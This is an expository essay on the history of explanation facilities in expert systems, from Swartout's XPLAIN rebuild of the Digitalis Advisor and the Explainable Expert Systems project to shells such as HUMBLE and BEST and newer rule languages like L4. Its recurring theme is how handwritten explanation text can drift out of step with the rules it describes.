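In the spring of 1979, Swartout held a series of informal trials to find out what medical users would want to know. Medical students and fellows (doctors in specialist training) ran the Advisor and asked questions aloud as they thought of them, and Swartout answered the questions himself. He taped the conversations and had transcripts, but did not analyze them formally. His 1983 paper groups the questions into three kinds.

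Some questions were about the program's methods. One participant asked how it calculated its "body store goal", the target amount of the drug in the patient's body, because the figure was a little lower than expected. The old Advisor's explanation routines could answer this by describing the procedure.

Others asked for a justification. After looking over the recommendations, one participant asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, and that even surgery on another part of the body can make a patient more sensitive to digitalis. The old routines could not produce this answer. (The published versions disagree about how it ended. In the thesis report, the program "wants to hold digitalis", which in a hospital would normally mean not giving it for a while, while both later papers have it temporarily reducing the level.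 Even an explanation by the person who knew the program best needed some tidying up.)

The remaining kind concerned the program's own questions. One of the Advisor's questions was "IS THE RENAL FUNCTION STABLE?", with the possible answers stable and unstable. One participant had a patient whose kidneys were not working normally but were not getting worse, and wasn't sure which to choose. Swartout confirmed that this counted as stable.

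The trials are modest evidence. Swartout gives neither the number of participants nor a count of each kind of question, so readers cannot tell whether requests for reasons were common or rare. He also wrote the explanation routines and answered the questions himself, and participants may well have asked him things they would never have typed into a computer. Even the number of kinds is a little uncertain, because the last group began partly as a category for leftovers. The thesis report describes it as questions it does not address, most of which "seem to involve confusion about the meaning of terms".

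Still, the examples show needs that a list of objections to canned text could easily miss. A programmer might have anticipated the question about surgery and stored an answer to it. The question about kidneys is harder to plan for, because it depends on how a particular reader understands an ordinary word. It also comes before the program has given any advice. A physician who misunderstands "stable" will enter the wrong answer, and the program may then recommend the wrong dose and explain its calculation correctly. Swartout thought that to handle such a question, a program would have to model how the user's understanding of a term might differ from its own, which neither version of the Advisor could do.

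## XPLAIN and Explainable Expert Systems: deriving program and explanation from one source

The programmer of the old Digitalis Advisor knew the reasons for its steps but left them out of the program. Swartout solved this by giving a computer enough medical knowledge to write the program itself and having it record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, rewrote major portions of the Advisor in this way. Its explanation routines could then look up the reason for a step in the record.

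### From medical facts to a dosing program

XPLAIN's automatic programmer, the Writer, used two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about the heart and the drug, mostly about cause and effect. The domain principles were general methods for tasks such as prescribing a drug. Swartout compared the model to what medical students learn in class during their first two years, and the principles to what they learn over the next two by watching experienced doctors.

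In simplified form, these facts matter for potassium and calcium:

```
decreased potassium     causes     increased automaticity
increased calcium       causes     increased automaticity
increased digitalis     causes     increased automaticity
increased automaticity  may cause  ventricular fibrillation
```

Ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood. The model marks it as dangerous but contains no advice on how to avoid it. The advice comes from a domain principle, which runs roughly like this, with the blanks in capitals:

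```
Goal:       anticipate the toxicity of a DRUG
Rationale:  a FINDING causes a DANGEROUS CHANGE,
            and more of the DRUG causes it too
Method:     if the FINDING exists, reduce the dose
            otherwise, maintain the dose
```

The Writer begins with the goal "Administer Digitalis" and breaks it into more specific goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity. It looks for a principle with a matching goal, then searches the domain model for every finding that fits the rationale. Decreased potassium fits, because it and increased digitalis both lead through automaticity to fibrillation. Increased calcium fits for the same reason. For each match, the Writer copies the method and fills in the blanks. The copy for potassium is:

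```
if decreased serum potassium exists
    then reduce the dose of digitalis
    else maintain the dose of digitalis
```

Each line now becomes a goal. The Writer still has to find a way to determine whether potassium is low and a way to reduce the dose. It keeps refining goals until it reaches system primitives, which are built-in operations such as multiplying two numbers or setting a variable. The resulting tree of goals, called the refinement structure, records how the program was derived. The Writer saves it along with the facts that each principle matched.

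The copies for potassium and calcium don't cover a patient who has both problems. The Writer treats this case as another goal and finds a principle for chaining the two checks, so that the second reduction starts from the dose left by the first. The principle applies only if neither finding causes the other, because otherwise the program would reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. The effects must also add up, so that having both is worse than having one. Finally, each reduction must multiply the dose by a constant below one, because repeated subtraction could make the dose negative. For example, subtracting 0.1 three times from a dose of 0.25 would leave −0.05.

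### From the record to a sentence

When the finished program asks for the potassium level and the physician types "why?", it prints four sentences. Swartout described where each comes from:

| What the program prints | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity." | the goal above the current step |
| "Decreased serum potassium causes increased automaticity", which may lead to ventricular fibrillation | one half of the rationale, with the matched facts in its blanks |
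| "Increased digitalis also causes increased automaticity." | the other half of the rationale |
| "if the system observes decreased serum potassium, it reduces the dose of digitalis" | the method, with its blanks filled in the same way |

The two middle sentences give the justification that the old Advisor could not. They state the same two facts that the Writer needed to put the potassium check into the program, and nobody wrote the sentences for this question.

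If the physician next asks why the program requests the calcium level, the answer is shorter and includes the words "as with decreased serum potassium". The explanation routines keep track of what they have already displayed, so the comparison appears only after the user has read about potassium.

XPLAIN could also filter out the bookkeeping that had cluttered the old traces. Whoever wrote a principle could label a step with a viewpoint, meaning the kind of reader it would interest. The explanation routines left out steps labeled as computer matters for physicians and could put them back for maintenance programmers. Every copy of a step inherited its label because the label was part of the principle.

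### Changing a fact

Two hypothetical edits show how program and explanation change together. In the first, new research finds that low potassium has no effect on automaticity, so someone deletes the link between the two from the domain model and runs the Writer again. Low potassium no longer matches the rationale, so the new program doesn't check for it, ask for the potassium level or lower the dose because of it. The four sentences also disappear, because no match is left to produce them. A physician who asks about calcium now gets the full account of automaticity, because the program hasn't already given it.

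In the second edit, low potassium is dangerous for a different reason. It slows the electrical signals that pass through the heart, as digitalis also does in Swartout's model, and the result can be an abnormally slow heartbeat. If the model marks a slow heartbeat as dangerous, low potassium still fits the rationale, and the Writer produces the same check as before. But the answer to "why?" now gives slow conduction as the reason. A stored note would almost certainly still give the old reason, and testing the program's doses would not reveal the error, because the edit doesn't change them.

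Neither edit has any effect until someone runs the Writer again, because it writes the program once, not for each consultation. Until then, the physician should get the old program with the old reasons, which are out of date but consistent with each other. It would be worse if a maintainer changed the generated program by hand, because the refinement structure would still describe the version the Writer produced, and the explanations would again drift from the program. The method works only if people make their changes in the domain model and the principles.

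### Numbers, handwritten code and false facts

XPLAIN let programmers write some parts of a program by hand and have the Writer produce the rest. The explanation routines could translate the handwritten parts into English but had no derivation to draw on, so for those parts physicians got only the kind of explanation the old Advisor gave. XPLAIN also could not explain its primitives, such as multiplication, but Swartout thought this was usually harmless because they were so simple.

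A bigger gap is that XPLAIN could not justify its numbers, and with a drug that is so easy to overdose, much of the danger lies in getting those wrong. The causal links in the domain model carried no weights, so the Writer could derive that a dose should be lower but not by how much. When the program needed a constant, XPLAIN asked the developer for one. The 0.8 in the calcium reduction presumably came from the developer. The developer probably also supplied the weights that the program used to judge whether a patient already showed signs of poisoning. It multiplied its score for highly specific signs by 4, for moderately specific signs by 2 and for nonspecific signs by 1, then added the results. XPLAIN could print this formula with its current weights, but it could not tell a physician why highly specific signs counted four times as much as nonspecific ones.

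XPLAIN also could not explain the conditions attached to a principle. Swartout had assumed that these would interest only programmers, but later conceded that whether two effects add together is a medical question. A physician whose patient had both low potassium and high calcium could therefore read why each reduction was made, but not why both were.

Some explanations were incomplete because of how the Writer searched. It accepted only one match for each finding, even if the finding caused several dangerous changes, since one was enough to justify a check. The resulting explanation would name only one danger, and a physician might reasonably assume there were no others.

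Finally, the Writer did not check the facts in the domain model. If someone entered "increased potassium" where the model should have "decreased potassium", the Writer would produce a program that lowered the dose for the wrong patients, along with a fluent justification. The explanation would match the program exactly but repeat its medical error. A cardiologist who read that increased potassium causes increased automaticity could still object, whereas the old Advisor would have shown only a number changing.

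### The thyroid rule

The old Advisor treated the thyroid disease myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium. When Swartout rebuilt the program, he had to state how myxedema adds to the danger of digitalis so that the Writer could produce the same check. He found that myxedema was not causally additive with the other sensitivities, so it would not meet the conditions of the principle for combining them.

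Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema therefore belonged in the pharmacokinetic model, the part of the program that calculates how quickly the body gets rid of the drug, rather than with the sensitivities. He came to a similar view of advanced age, another of the six original sensitivities.

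An error had survived in a working program whose explanations accurately described what the program did, and it was discovered when somebody had to write down a reason. Although this is a single case, it is good evidence for making people state their reasons. It is weaker evidence for the Writer as a safeguard, because the Writer would have accepted a false link from myxedema to automaticity if a less careful developer had entered one.

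The correction was also unfinished. The 1983 XPLAIN version had stopped handling myxedema incorrectly, but it didn't yet have the pharmacokinetic model it needed to handle it correctly. And since XPLAIN could not explain conditions, a physician could not have used it to find out why the program no longer asked about the thyroid.

### White lies

XPLAIN could leave out details but never deliberately distorted an explanation, which Swartout regarded as a limitation. He called teachers' simplifications "white lies" and noticed that many of them are earlier versions of a theory that people once thought was complete. This led to his idea of using the Advisor's old potassium threshold to introduce the sliding reduction that replaced it.

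When someone changed a principle and ran the Writer again, XPLAIN discarded the old principle and the old program. Swartout proposed keeping both and recording where the two refinement structures differed, and whether a new principle or a new fact had caused the difference. The system could then explain the old version before the new one, though he added that this would be pointless when the new one was simpler.

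With some invented numbers, the lie looks less white for certain patients. Say the old rule multiplied the dose by 0.8 whenever potassium was below 3.5, while the new one multiplies it by a factor that slides from 1 at a level of 3.5 down to 0.7 at 2.5. For a starting dose of 0.25:

| Potassium level | Dose under the old rule | Dose under the sliding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.20 | 0.2425 |
| 2.8 | 0.20 | 0.1975 |
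| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.175 |

The old rule is fine as an introduction, since it teaches that low potassium calls for less digitalis, but the dose it gives for the patient at 3.4 is off by about a fifth. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes a test that separates these uses: a coarser account is acceptable if it keeps the structure that matters for the decision and the reader knows that it is approximate. Swartout's teacher corrects the approximation only after the student has absorbed it. That order is reasonable in a classroom, but a physician at a bedside may stop reading before reaching the correction.

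Swartout also had a use for the old versions that did not involve lying. A physician who last used the program when it had the threshold might wonder why a slightly low potassium level now leads to a much smaller reduction. The program could explain the difference using its record of both versions and the reason for the change.

### Replacing SETQ with SETF

Swartout and his colleagues developed the approach further in the Explainable Expert Systems project, which ran from 1985 to 1993 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, place it within the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, found three faults in conventional expert systems. Their rules mixed facts, methods and terminology.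 The systems kept no record of their design. Their explanations came from templates or canned text, so they couldn't rephrase an answer that the user had not understood. XPLAIN had already addressed the first two faults.

The project's main example was the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to programs in the language Common Lisp. In Common Lisp, `(setq x 1)` stores the value 1 in the variable `x`. `(setf x 1)` does the same, but SETF can also store values in other places, such as the first position in a list. A conventional advisor might just contain the rule "replace SETQ with SETF". The project's framework derived that advice from general plans and from facts such as these:

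- SETQ can assign a value to a simple variable, which is a storage location named by a symbol.
- SETF can assign a value to a generalized variable, which is a storage location named by any access function.
- A transformation enhances maintainability if the new construct has a more general use than the old one.

The derivation starts when the user asks for a program that is easier to maintain:

1. A general plan for improving any characteristic of a program turns this into the goal of applying transformations that enhance maintainability.
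2. No plan matches that goal, so the program writer splits it in two. One part covers local transformations, which need a look at only one expression, and the other covers transformations that involve several places in the program.
3. No plan matches the local part either. The program writer replaces "enhance maintainability" with its definition, which gives transformations whose new construct has a more general use.
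4. It splits this goal into one goal for each transformation of that kind, including SETQ to SETF.
5. Plans exist for these specific goals, and the program writer can finally produce the advice.

Paris calls steps 2 to 4 reformulations. Each replaces a goal with an equivalent one, using facts about what the words in the original goal mean. The program writer records every step in a refinement structure, which the report calls a design history.

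In the published session, the Advisor recommends SETF and the user asks why. It replies that it is trying to enhance maintainability and that this transformation does so. The user asks why again. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained the reason for enhancing maintainability. The Advisor instead treats the question as being about its last statement, as most people would, and answers with the definition from step 3 and the facts about the two constructs. When the user doesn't know what a generalized variable is, the Advisor defines it, and when the user types "Huh?", it gives examples instead.

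According to a footnote in the report, some readers may not agree that SETF makes a program easier to maintain. Paris answers that such users especially need to see the rationale. That's fair, but none of the facts she lists explains why more general constructs are easier to maintain. The knowledge base defines them that way, so a user who kept asking why would eventually reach someone's opinion about programming style.

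### What the accuracy guarantee covers

Moore and Paris based their fidelity requirement on this work. It is the first of their nine requirements for an explanation facility, and it rules out templates as well as canned text. MYCIN's template for "is" shows why their objection to templates was reasonable.

Their own system still used some prewritten material. Its text planner, which decided what to include in an explanation and in what order, used a library of strategies that people had written after studying human explanations. One strategy was to persuade someone to do something by naming a goal that the action serves. A separate program called Penman turned the finished plan into English. The strategies differ from MYCIN's templates mainly in how little they depend on the subject being explained. Editing the facts about SETQ cannot make a strategy false if it never mentions SETQ, but changing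 how the program writer records its goals might still break one.

Paris went further and called the explanations "always guaranteed to be accurate", even after changes to the system, because the program drew them from its own knowledge bases. This is close to right if "accurate" means only that an explanation matches the program. If people make every change in the knowledge bases, and the planner and Penman work properly, the facts and steps in an explanation are ones used to build the program, but those facts may still be false.

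*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that researchers use "fidelity" for two closely related properties, correctness and completeness. The project's design did a lot to make explanations correct, but how complete they were depended on what the planner left out. When the user first asked why to replace SETQ, the planner found six goals that the replacement served, ranging from applying this one transformation to enhancing the program. It chose maintainability, the most specific goal that the user was known to share. If its record of the user had lacked that goal, it could have proceeded on an assumption about the user's goals.

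Moore and Paris published another explanation of the same advice, which contrasts SETQ and SETF directly. They mention that the knowledge base contained many differences between the two constructs, and that the planner picked the one relevant to maintainability. By the standard in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, the explanation can leave out the other differences and still be faithful, though less complete, as long as what remains is true and any factor it presents as decisive really was. The explanation meets this standard because generality of use did decide the matter in the derivation.

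But in the notation of both papers, the planner's goal at that point is for the user to be persuaded to make the replacement. If the knowledge base had also contained a drawback of SETF, a strategy for persuading would not have used it. The user could get a one-sided account even if every sentence came straight from the knowledge base. An adviser that people consult about drugs should probably not aim to persuade by default.

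The wording can also be misread. In the first reply, the statement that the transformation "enhances maintainability" sounds like a finding about programs that people have maintained. The user learns only from the second reply that the phrase is a definition.

### Whether the extra work pays

Swartout and Moore proposed five criteria for explanations in 1993, which *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) lists as fidelity, understandability, sufficiency, low construction overhead and efficiency. The last two are about cost: explanation should not make a program much harder to build or slower to run. (The 2026 paper uses the list for a very different kind of program, a classifier of graphs, and turns only the first three criteria into measurements.)

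An obvious objection to XPLAIN is that automatic programming is too hard, and that building a program to write a dosing program takes far more work than writing the dosing program itself. Swartout thought so too at first, and planned to write the record of the program's development by hand. This would have given better explanations, but it would also have brought back the problem of keeping the record and the program consistent. As he worked, he found that most of the difficulty lay in representing the medical knowledge well enough for an explanation to draw on it. Once he had done that, getting the computer to write the program was not much harder. He suspected that this was true in general, and that there was no easier way to produce explanations based on an understanding of the program.

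Swartout also considered having a system analyze an existing program and infer the reason for each step, so that any program could have explanations whether or not its programmers had planned for them. He objected that the analyzer would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN and that its inferences would still be ambiguous. The thyroid rule illustrates the ambiguity, although he didn't use it as an example. From a line of code that multiplies the dose by 0.67, an analyzer could infer either that myxedema makes patients more sensitive to the drug or that it slows excretion, since both are reasons to give less of it.

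Researchers on the later project answered the objection about extra work by arguing that the same work makes a program easier to maintain. Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) had already named both aims in their title, *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*. According to Paris, a small change to a conventional system can affect many rules, all of which the maintainer has to find. In the new framework, the maintainer changes one fact or plan and the program writer derives the system again. Parts of the knowledge can also be reused in other programs. Swartout expected most of his principles for anticipating digitalis sensitivities to work for any drug, given a new domain model, and Moore and Paris reused many of their explanation strategies in several fields.

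This argument is plausible, but whether the extra work saves time overall depends on how long people use the program and how often they change it. If the knowledge bases took an extra 40 weeks to build and saved half a week on each later change, it would take 80 changes to recover the time. A program that people revise every month for ten years would reach that number, but a prototype would not.

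The project built three prototype expert systems, described in the report as "demonstration-size". They were the Program Enhancement Advisor; a system for diagnosing faults in local computer networks, made with the Digital Equipment Corporation; and a system to assist cardiologists in intensive care, made with Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. Paris gives no figures for how long any of them took to build or change. The XPLAIN version of the Digitalis Advisor was also unfinished. In 1983 it still lacked the routines for judging whether a patient was improving and adjusting the dose accordingly. So the maintenance savings that were supposed to justify the effort remained a prediction.

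Other researchers did take up parts of the work. A doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania used the framework to build an expert system for his thesis. Paris lists three further groups, two in Germany and one in Pittsburgh, that adopted the text planner. The planner was much easier to adopt because it could be attached to programs written in other ways, but those programs lacked the derivation that had been the reason to trust its explanations.

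## Expert system shells and later rule languages: text attached to each rule

Outside research laboratories, people often built expert systems with a shell, a program that has a rule interpreter, an editor and explanation commands but no knowledge of any subject. The customer supplies the rules. In 1990 Tong wrote in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial shells had adopted MYCIN's way of explaining a consultation from its execution trace, but that most explained the rules themselves only with canned text attached to rules and variables. Tong gave no count and named no products, so this is one researcher's judgment, but the manual for HUMBLE, a Xerox shell, describes the same design.

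### HUMBLE: a text box in every rule

Piersol (1987), in *HUMBLE V2.0 Reference Manual*, divides a rule into a name, a "translation" and the statements that do the reasoning. The person writing a HUMBLE rule typed in the translation, whereas in MYCIN a program produced it. The formal grammar of HUMBLE's rule language lists the translation as a comment, and Piersol told rule writers that it would serve both as a comment and as part of the explanation.

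His tutorial builds a small knowledge base that decides where a group should have lunch. The first rule is about Piersol himself, and its translation is "If Kurt is going along then we should go to Robin's". The code is

```
if: (anyOf: Person have: [Name = 'Kurt'])
then: [Destination is: 'Robins' withCertainty: 0.6].
```

To get an explanation in HUMBLE, the user selects a conclusion with the mouse and picks "why" from a menu. HUMBLE introduces the author's text with a phrase such as "Since rule 'brecciaCheck' tells us" and also prints the conclusion with its certainty, a number from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The program fills in the rule's name and the certainty, so those stay correct after any edit, but the author's text is correct only if somebody has kept it up to date. The user can't tell which parts the program generated and which the author wrote.

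Piersol then edits the rule, because on Fridays he prefers a restaurant called Spring Garden. He gives Spring Garden a certainty of 0.7 on that day and rewrites the translation to mention it. If he had changed only the code, the program would have sent a colleague having lunch with him on a Friday to Spring Garden, but answered "why" by saying they should go to Robin's.

HUMBLE would not have caught the omission. When an author saves a rule, HUMBLE checks for missing brackets, misspelled parameter names and references to rules that don't exist. All the error messages in the manual concern the code.

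### BEST: printing the rule itself

Not every shell worked this way. Hardy and Joyce (1987), in *Basic expert system tool*, patented a shell for the IBM personal computer that they called BEST. Their company, Teknowledge, probably sold it under the name M.1. They wanted a rule language that people with little computer experience could read, and this let them use the rule as its own explanation. Their example is a program that chooses wine for a meal, with rules such as

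```
rule3: if tastiness = delicate then best-body = light cf 80.
```

Here "cf" is a certainty factor, on a scale up to 100. When the program asks whether the flavor of the meal is delicate, average or strong, the user can type "why". BEST then displays a message that the answer will help determine whether a certain rule applies, prints the rule, and lists the labels of the other rules it is considering. If the rule is edited, the next explanation reflects the change, as in MYCIN. Unlike MYCIN, BEST needs no templates, because its rules are already close to English.

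But the printed rule doesn't explain why delicate food goes with a light wine, or what 80 means. A comment in the wine rules defines 80 as "almost certain", 60 as "probably" and 30 as "slight evidence". Users never saw this comment because BEST deletes comments when it loads a knowledge base, since its search routines assume that they are gone.

Some customers evidently wanted more than the printed rule. *Explanation of Construction Engineering Knowledge in Expert Systems*, a 1988 paper, presents an add-on program for M.1, written in C. The program let users ask for progressively more detailed explanations and could open text files of help, warnings, assumptions and conclusions. These files reintroduced prewritten text into a shell that could already display its rules accurately.

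### Why builders wrote the text by hand

MYCIN's builders could write a template for each of 60 primitives because they had designed the primitives themselves, but a shell's maker did not know what customers would put into it. Piersol suggested anything from ten rules about lunch to a thousand about telling anthrax from cholera. HUMBLE also let authors insert any code in Smalltalk, a general programming language, into the middle of a rule, and no fixed set of templates could have put all of that into good English. A text box worked for every rule and took the maker almost no effort to provide. The rule's author had to write only a sentence or two, while the rule was still fresh in mind.

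Handwritten text could also be much easier to read. The last version of Piersol's lunch rule rates nine restaurants, one of them differently on Fridays, so a literal translation would list ten conclusions with their certainties. His own text names the places Kurt likes, then the ones he dislikes, "most especially the Good Earth", which has the lowest rating at −0.7. That phrase is a good summary, but it would become false if someone raised the Good Earth's rating to −0.2.

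The strongest reason for attaching text to a rule was that its author could write down what the rule left out. In 1990 Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, recommended building systems from "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" rules. They argued that an expert's more abstract knowledge, such as the goals behind a rule or even the budget at the time, tends to disappear as developers turn it into rules, much as a compiler discards comments. When users later question the system, the true explanation may no longer be available. Fennel and Johannes thought developers should collect reasons in their first interviews with the expert, and that simple English was often the best way to store them.

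Swartout had also started from the problem of missing reasons. His solution was to represent the reasons formally and derive the program from them, but few developers adopted it. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observed that language generation had not become central to expert system development, although everyone agreed that explanation was desirable. They cited a popular textbook that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction and doesn't mention it again in the remaining 600 pages. They suspected that developers found frameworks like Explainable Expert Systems onerous because the extra representation didn't seem to help with the system's main job of reasoning.

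They proposed that one person write the rules and a "communication engineer" design a second, simpler model of the subject for use in explanations. The expert system fills in this model as it reasons, and a text planner turns the result into English. They tried this on a program that recommends defenses against threats to computer systems. In its rules, the relation "prevents" connects five things: a defense, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and any damage that would negate the defense. In the explanation model, "prevents" connects only the defense and the damage it prevents. A sentence built from that link is easier to read, but it leaves out what would negate the defense. The rule writer can also ignore explanations, so somebody else has to notice when a new rule needs something the explanation model lacks.

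### Where the text and the rule disagree

Piersol's manual includes a complete listing of ROX, a knowledge base for identifying rocks that came with HUMBLE. It has 27 rules, each with its translation, so a reader can check one against the other. Four of them disagree about a threshold:

| Rule | Condition in the author's text | Condition in the code |
|---|---|---|
| phaneriticQuartz | quartz above 10% suggests granite or diorite | 10% or more |
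| phaneriticKSpar | potassium feldspar above 15% suggests granite or, less strongly, diorite | above 15% for granite, 15% or more for diorite |
| aphaniticColor | a color value above 50 means basalt | 50 or more |
| metaSedCheck | grains larger than 4 mm mean meta-conglomerate | 4 mm or more |

The differences matter only when a measurement is exactly at the threshold, but people who estimate the amount of quartz in a rock by eye will often enter a round number like 10. HUMBLE would then count the quartz as evidence for granite, but a user who asked why would read that the rule requires more than 10%.

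The translation of a fifth rule, porphyriticCheck, omits a condition. It describes an igneous rock with some large crystals as porphyritic, but the code also requires HUMBLE to have already found a name for the rock. HUMBLE therefore never applies the label to a rock it can't name, and the user can't learn why from the text.

Piersol doesn't give the history of these rules, so the rules and their translations may have matched at first or may never have matched. "Larger than 4 mm" could be loose English for "4 mm or more". Still, one translation in five is slightly wrong or incomplete in a short example that the vendor chose to publish.

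Elsewhere in the manual, the translation of a sample rule about soil reads that litmus more than 50% blue indicates high acidity. The code compares the litmus reading with a parameter called `acidityCutoff`, so the text would still give 50% if someone changed the cutoff. A worse problem is that acid turns litmus red. The code doesn't specify a color, so it might correctly measure redness and only the translation would be wrong, or the rule might be backwards too.

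The lunch example contains what looks like real drift, though between the program and its manual. Piersol prints a consultation for himself and a colleague called Rae, with scores for twelve restaurants. Two positive certainties *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so Robin's, with 0.6 from Kurt and 0.7 from Rae, gets 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88, as printed. Ten of the twelve scores follow from the published rules in this way or by the matching formulas for negative and mixed certainties. The other two don't:

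| Restaurant | Kurt's published rule | Rae's published rule | Expected score | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes Market | not mentioned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fuddruckers | not mentioned | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

HUMBLE would produce both printed scores if Kurt's rule had also contained 0.5 for Hughes Market and −0.5 for Fuddruckers. Most likely, the rule contained these values when Piersol ran the consultation, and he printed a different version of it.

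A comment in the BEST patent's wine rules has a similar problem. It tells the reader to compare rules 25 and 28 to see how the program treats a preference for red or white wine. Rule 28 does concern that preference, but rule 25 is about cream sauce. The comment would make sense if it meant rule 26. The numbering also jumps from 9 to 11, so somebody probably added, removed or renumbered rules without updating the comment. The mistake could mislead only a maintainer in BEST, whereas HUMBLE would have shown a sentence in the same position to the user.

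None of these examples shows that a wrong explanation harmed anyone, and three demonstration programs and one sample rule are far too few to estimate how common such errors were in working systems.

### How often rules change

How quickly attached text goes out of date depends largely on how often people edit the rules. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, thought a main reason so few organizations had accepted knowledge bases was that they were hard to keep up to date. They believed that most changes to ordinary software correct or improve it, while a knowledge base has to follow changes in the outside world. In law, a rule can change overnight when a legislature amends a statute or a court decides a case. Their test application was a system to help British Coal's inspectors deal with claims.

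An expert system's rules may keep changing even when its subject is stable. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites a report by Compton and colleagues on an expert system that always needed one more important addition and one more essential change.

As an invented example, suppose a system has 500 rules, and each year its maintainers make 100 edits that require a change to the attached text. If they forget to change the text once in 20 times, five explanations become outdated each year. After ten years, as many as 50 rules, a tenth of the total, could have false explanations. Regular rereading would reduce that number. With only ten such edits a year, it would take a century to reach 50.

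Bench-Capon and Coenen designed tools to help with the edits. One draws a map of the rules, another looks for contradictions, and a "jeopardy" tool finds rules that may no longer work after a change elsewhere. For example, if a maintainer removes a permitted value from a definition, the jeopardy tool lists every rule that uses the value. The tools can compare rules with each other and with definitions because both are written in a formal language. They cannot check whether an English sentence is still true, but a maintainer could at least use the jeopardy tool's list to find which sentences to reread.

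Menzies describes a general form of this difficulty, the recursive maintenance problem, in which any knowledge stored to help people maintain a knowledge base needs maintenance too. A "because" text that records a rule's purpose helps the next maintainer only if the previous one kept it accurate. Fennel and Johannes wanted the explanatory information stored with each rule to include pointers to the cases or tests that led to it. A maintainer who edits the rule could rerun those cases and see whether the stated reason still fits the results.

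### Handwritten text with values from the program

Some systems combined an author's text with facts from the program. Tong's system, JEMAH, translated English into Malay using grammar rules. For each grammar, a separate file held a handwritten description of every rule, along with its author and the date it was last modified. When a user asked how JEMAH had translated a word, it listed the rules it had applied. Under each rule's description, it printed the changes the rule had made, taken from the stored history of the translation.

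In Tong's example, one rule attaches a clause to a sentence "as circumstantial", meaning that the clause gives the circumstances of the action. The line below this description shows the change `(SF CIRC)`. If a linguist edited the rule to give the clause a different role, the code would change but the description would still contain the word "circumstantial". A linguist reading both lines could spot the mismatch, but a translator who didn't know the notation probably couldn't.

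Placing the values inside the sentence makes a mismatch harder to see. KnowledgeWorks, a commercial rule system from LispWorks, comes with an example of an explanation facility for a rule that assigns trucks to loads. LispWorks' *Meta Rule Protocol* gives the rule three texts. The "why" text explains what allowed the rule to run, the "what" text describes its effect, and the "because" text gives the ultimate reason:

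```
:because ("A customer requires ~S to be moved to ~S" ?l ?d)
```

The program replaces each `~S` with a value, here the load and its destination. The rule uses one variable, `?loc`, for the locations of both the truck and the load, so they must be in the same place. The "why" text ends with the statement that both are at that place.

Suppose the company starts sending trucks from other depots, and a programmer gives the truck's location its own variable, `?depot`. The rule can then assign a truck in Leeds to a load in York. The "why" text still uses `?loc`, which now holds only the load's location, so the dispatcher reads that both are in York. A fixed sentence would be just as false, but the correct city name makes this one look as if the program had checked it.

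The code in LispWorks' *Explanation Facility* keeps the explanation texts in a separate table linked to the rules, so a programmer can rewrite a rule without looking at its explanation. The "because" text could also become false without any edit to the rule, since none of the rule's conditions mentions a customer. If the company began using the program to move its own stock between warehouses, the stated reason would be wrong for those loads.

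### Current rule languages

Newer rule languages still use the design. Legalese documents a language called L4, in which lawyers and programmers can write the duties in a contract as rules. One example requires a buyer to pay an invoice of 1000 within 30 days. The rule ends with what happens otherwise:

```
LEST BREACH BY Buyer BECAUSE
  (CONCAT "failed to pay ", TOSTRING `the amount due`)
```

`CONCAT` joins two pieces of text, and `TOSTRING` turns a number into text. If the buyer hasn't paid by day 31, the program reports a breach with the reason "failed to pay 1000". The effect of an edit depends on which part of the rule changes:

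| Edit to the rule, with the reason left alone | Reason the program prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The amount due becomes 1200 | failed to pay 1200 | correct |
| The deadline becomes 14 days | failed to pay 1000 | true, but doesn't mention the deadline |
| The duty becomes delivering goods | failed to pay 1000 | false |

The original reason may also mislead even if nothing is edited. The rule requires a payment of exactly the amount due, so a buyer who sends 1100 by mistake would presumably be in breach for having "failed to pay 1000".

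Legalese advises authors to give each possible breach its own reason and to cite the contract clause it comes from. This is good advice because the reader can look up the clause and judge the matter independently. But clause numbers change when lawyers insert a new clause, and the citation would then fail in the same way as the comment about rule 25 in the wine program.

Other systems depend less on text written by the rule's author. Latchfield's *explainability reports* show a sample report from July 2025, with output from a rule engine called Vulcan for an online shop. The author named one rule "Special handling for large perishable orders". Next to the name, Vulcan prints the condition with the values it found: the quantity was 5, the item was perishable, and the rule did not apply because it requires a quantity above 10. If a programmer deleted the test for perishable goods, the old name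 would still appear, but the condition beside it would no longer contain that test. As in JEMAH, the reader can compare the label with the evidence, if they can follow a line of code. The report does not explain why large perishable orders need special handling.

SAP's EH&S Expert system works out data about hazardous substances, and it can show specialists a table of the data, rules and conditions that led to a result. The table contains only what the developer of the rules includes through extra instructions, so the developer can leave out details such as irrelevant interim results. This keeps the table short, but a later change to the rules can make an omitted interim result decisive. Unless somebody also updates the instructions, the table will then lack the step that decided the result, even though all its entries are true.

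## Rex: explanations that need not follow the program's reasoning

Some researchers thought an explanation need not follow the program's reasoning. Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, argued that most explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users, because they showed little more than a trace of the program's detailed steps. An engineer needs those steps to find a faulty rule, but a user mostly wants to know why the advice is sensible. Wick and Thompson thought that explaining this often requires reorganizing the reasoning substantially and adding knowledge the program never used.

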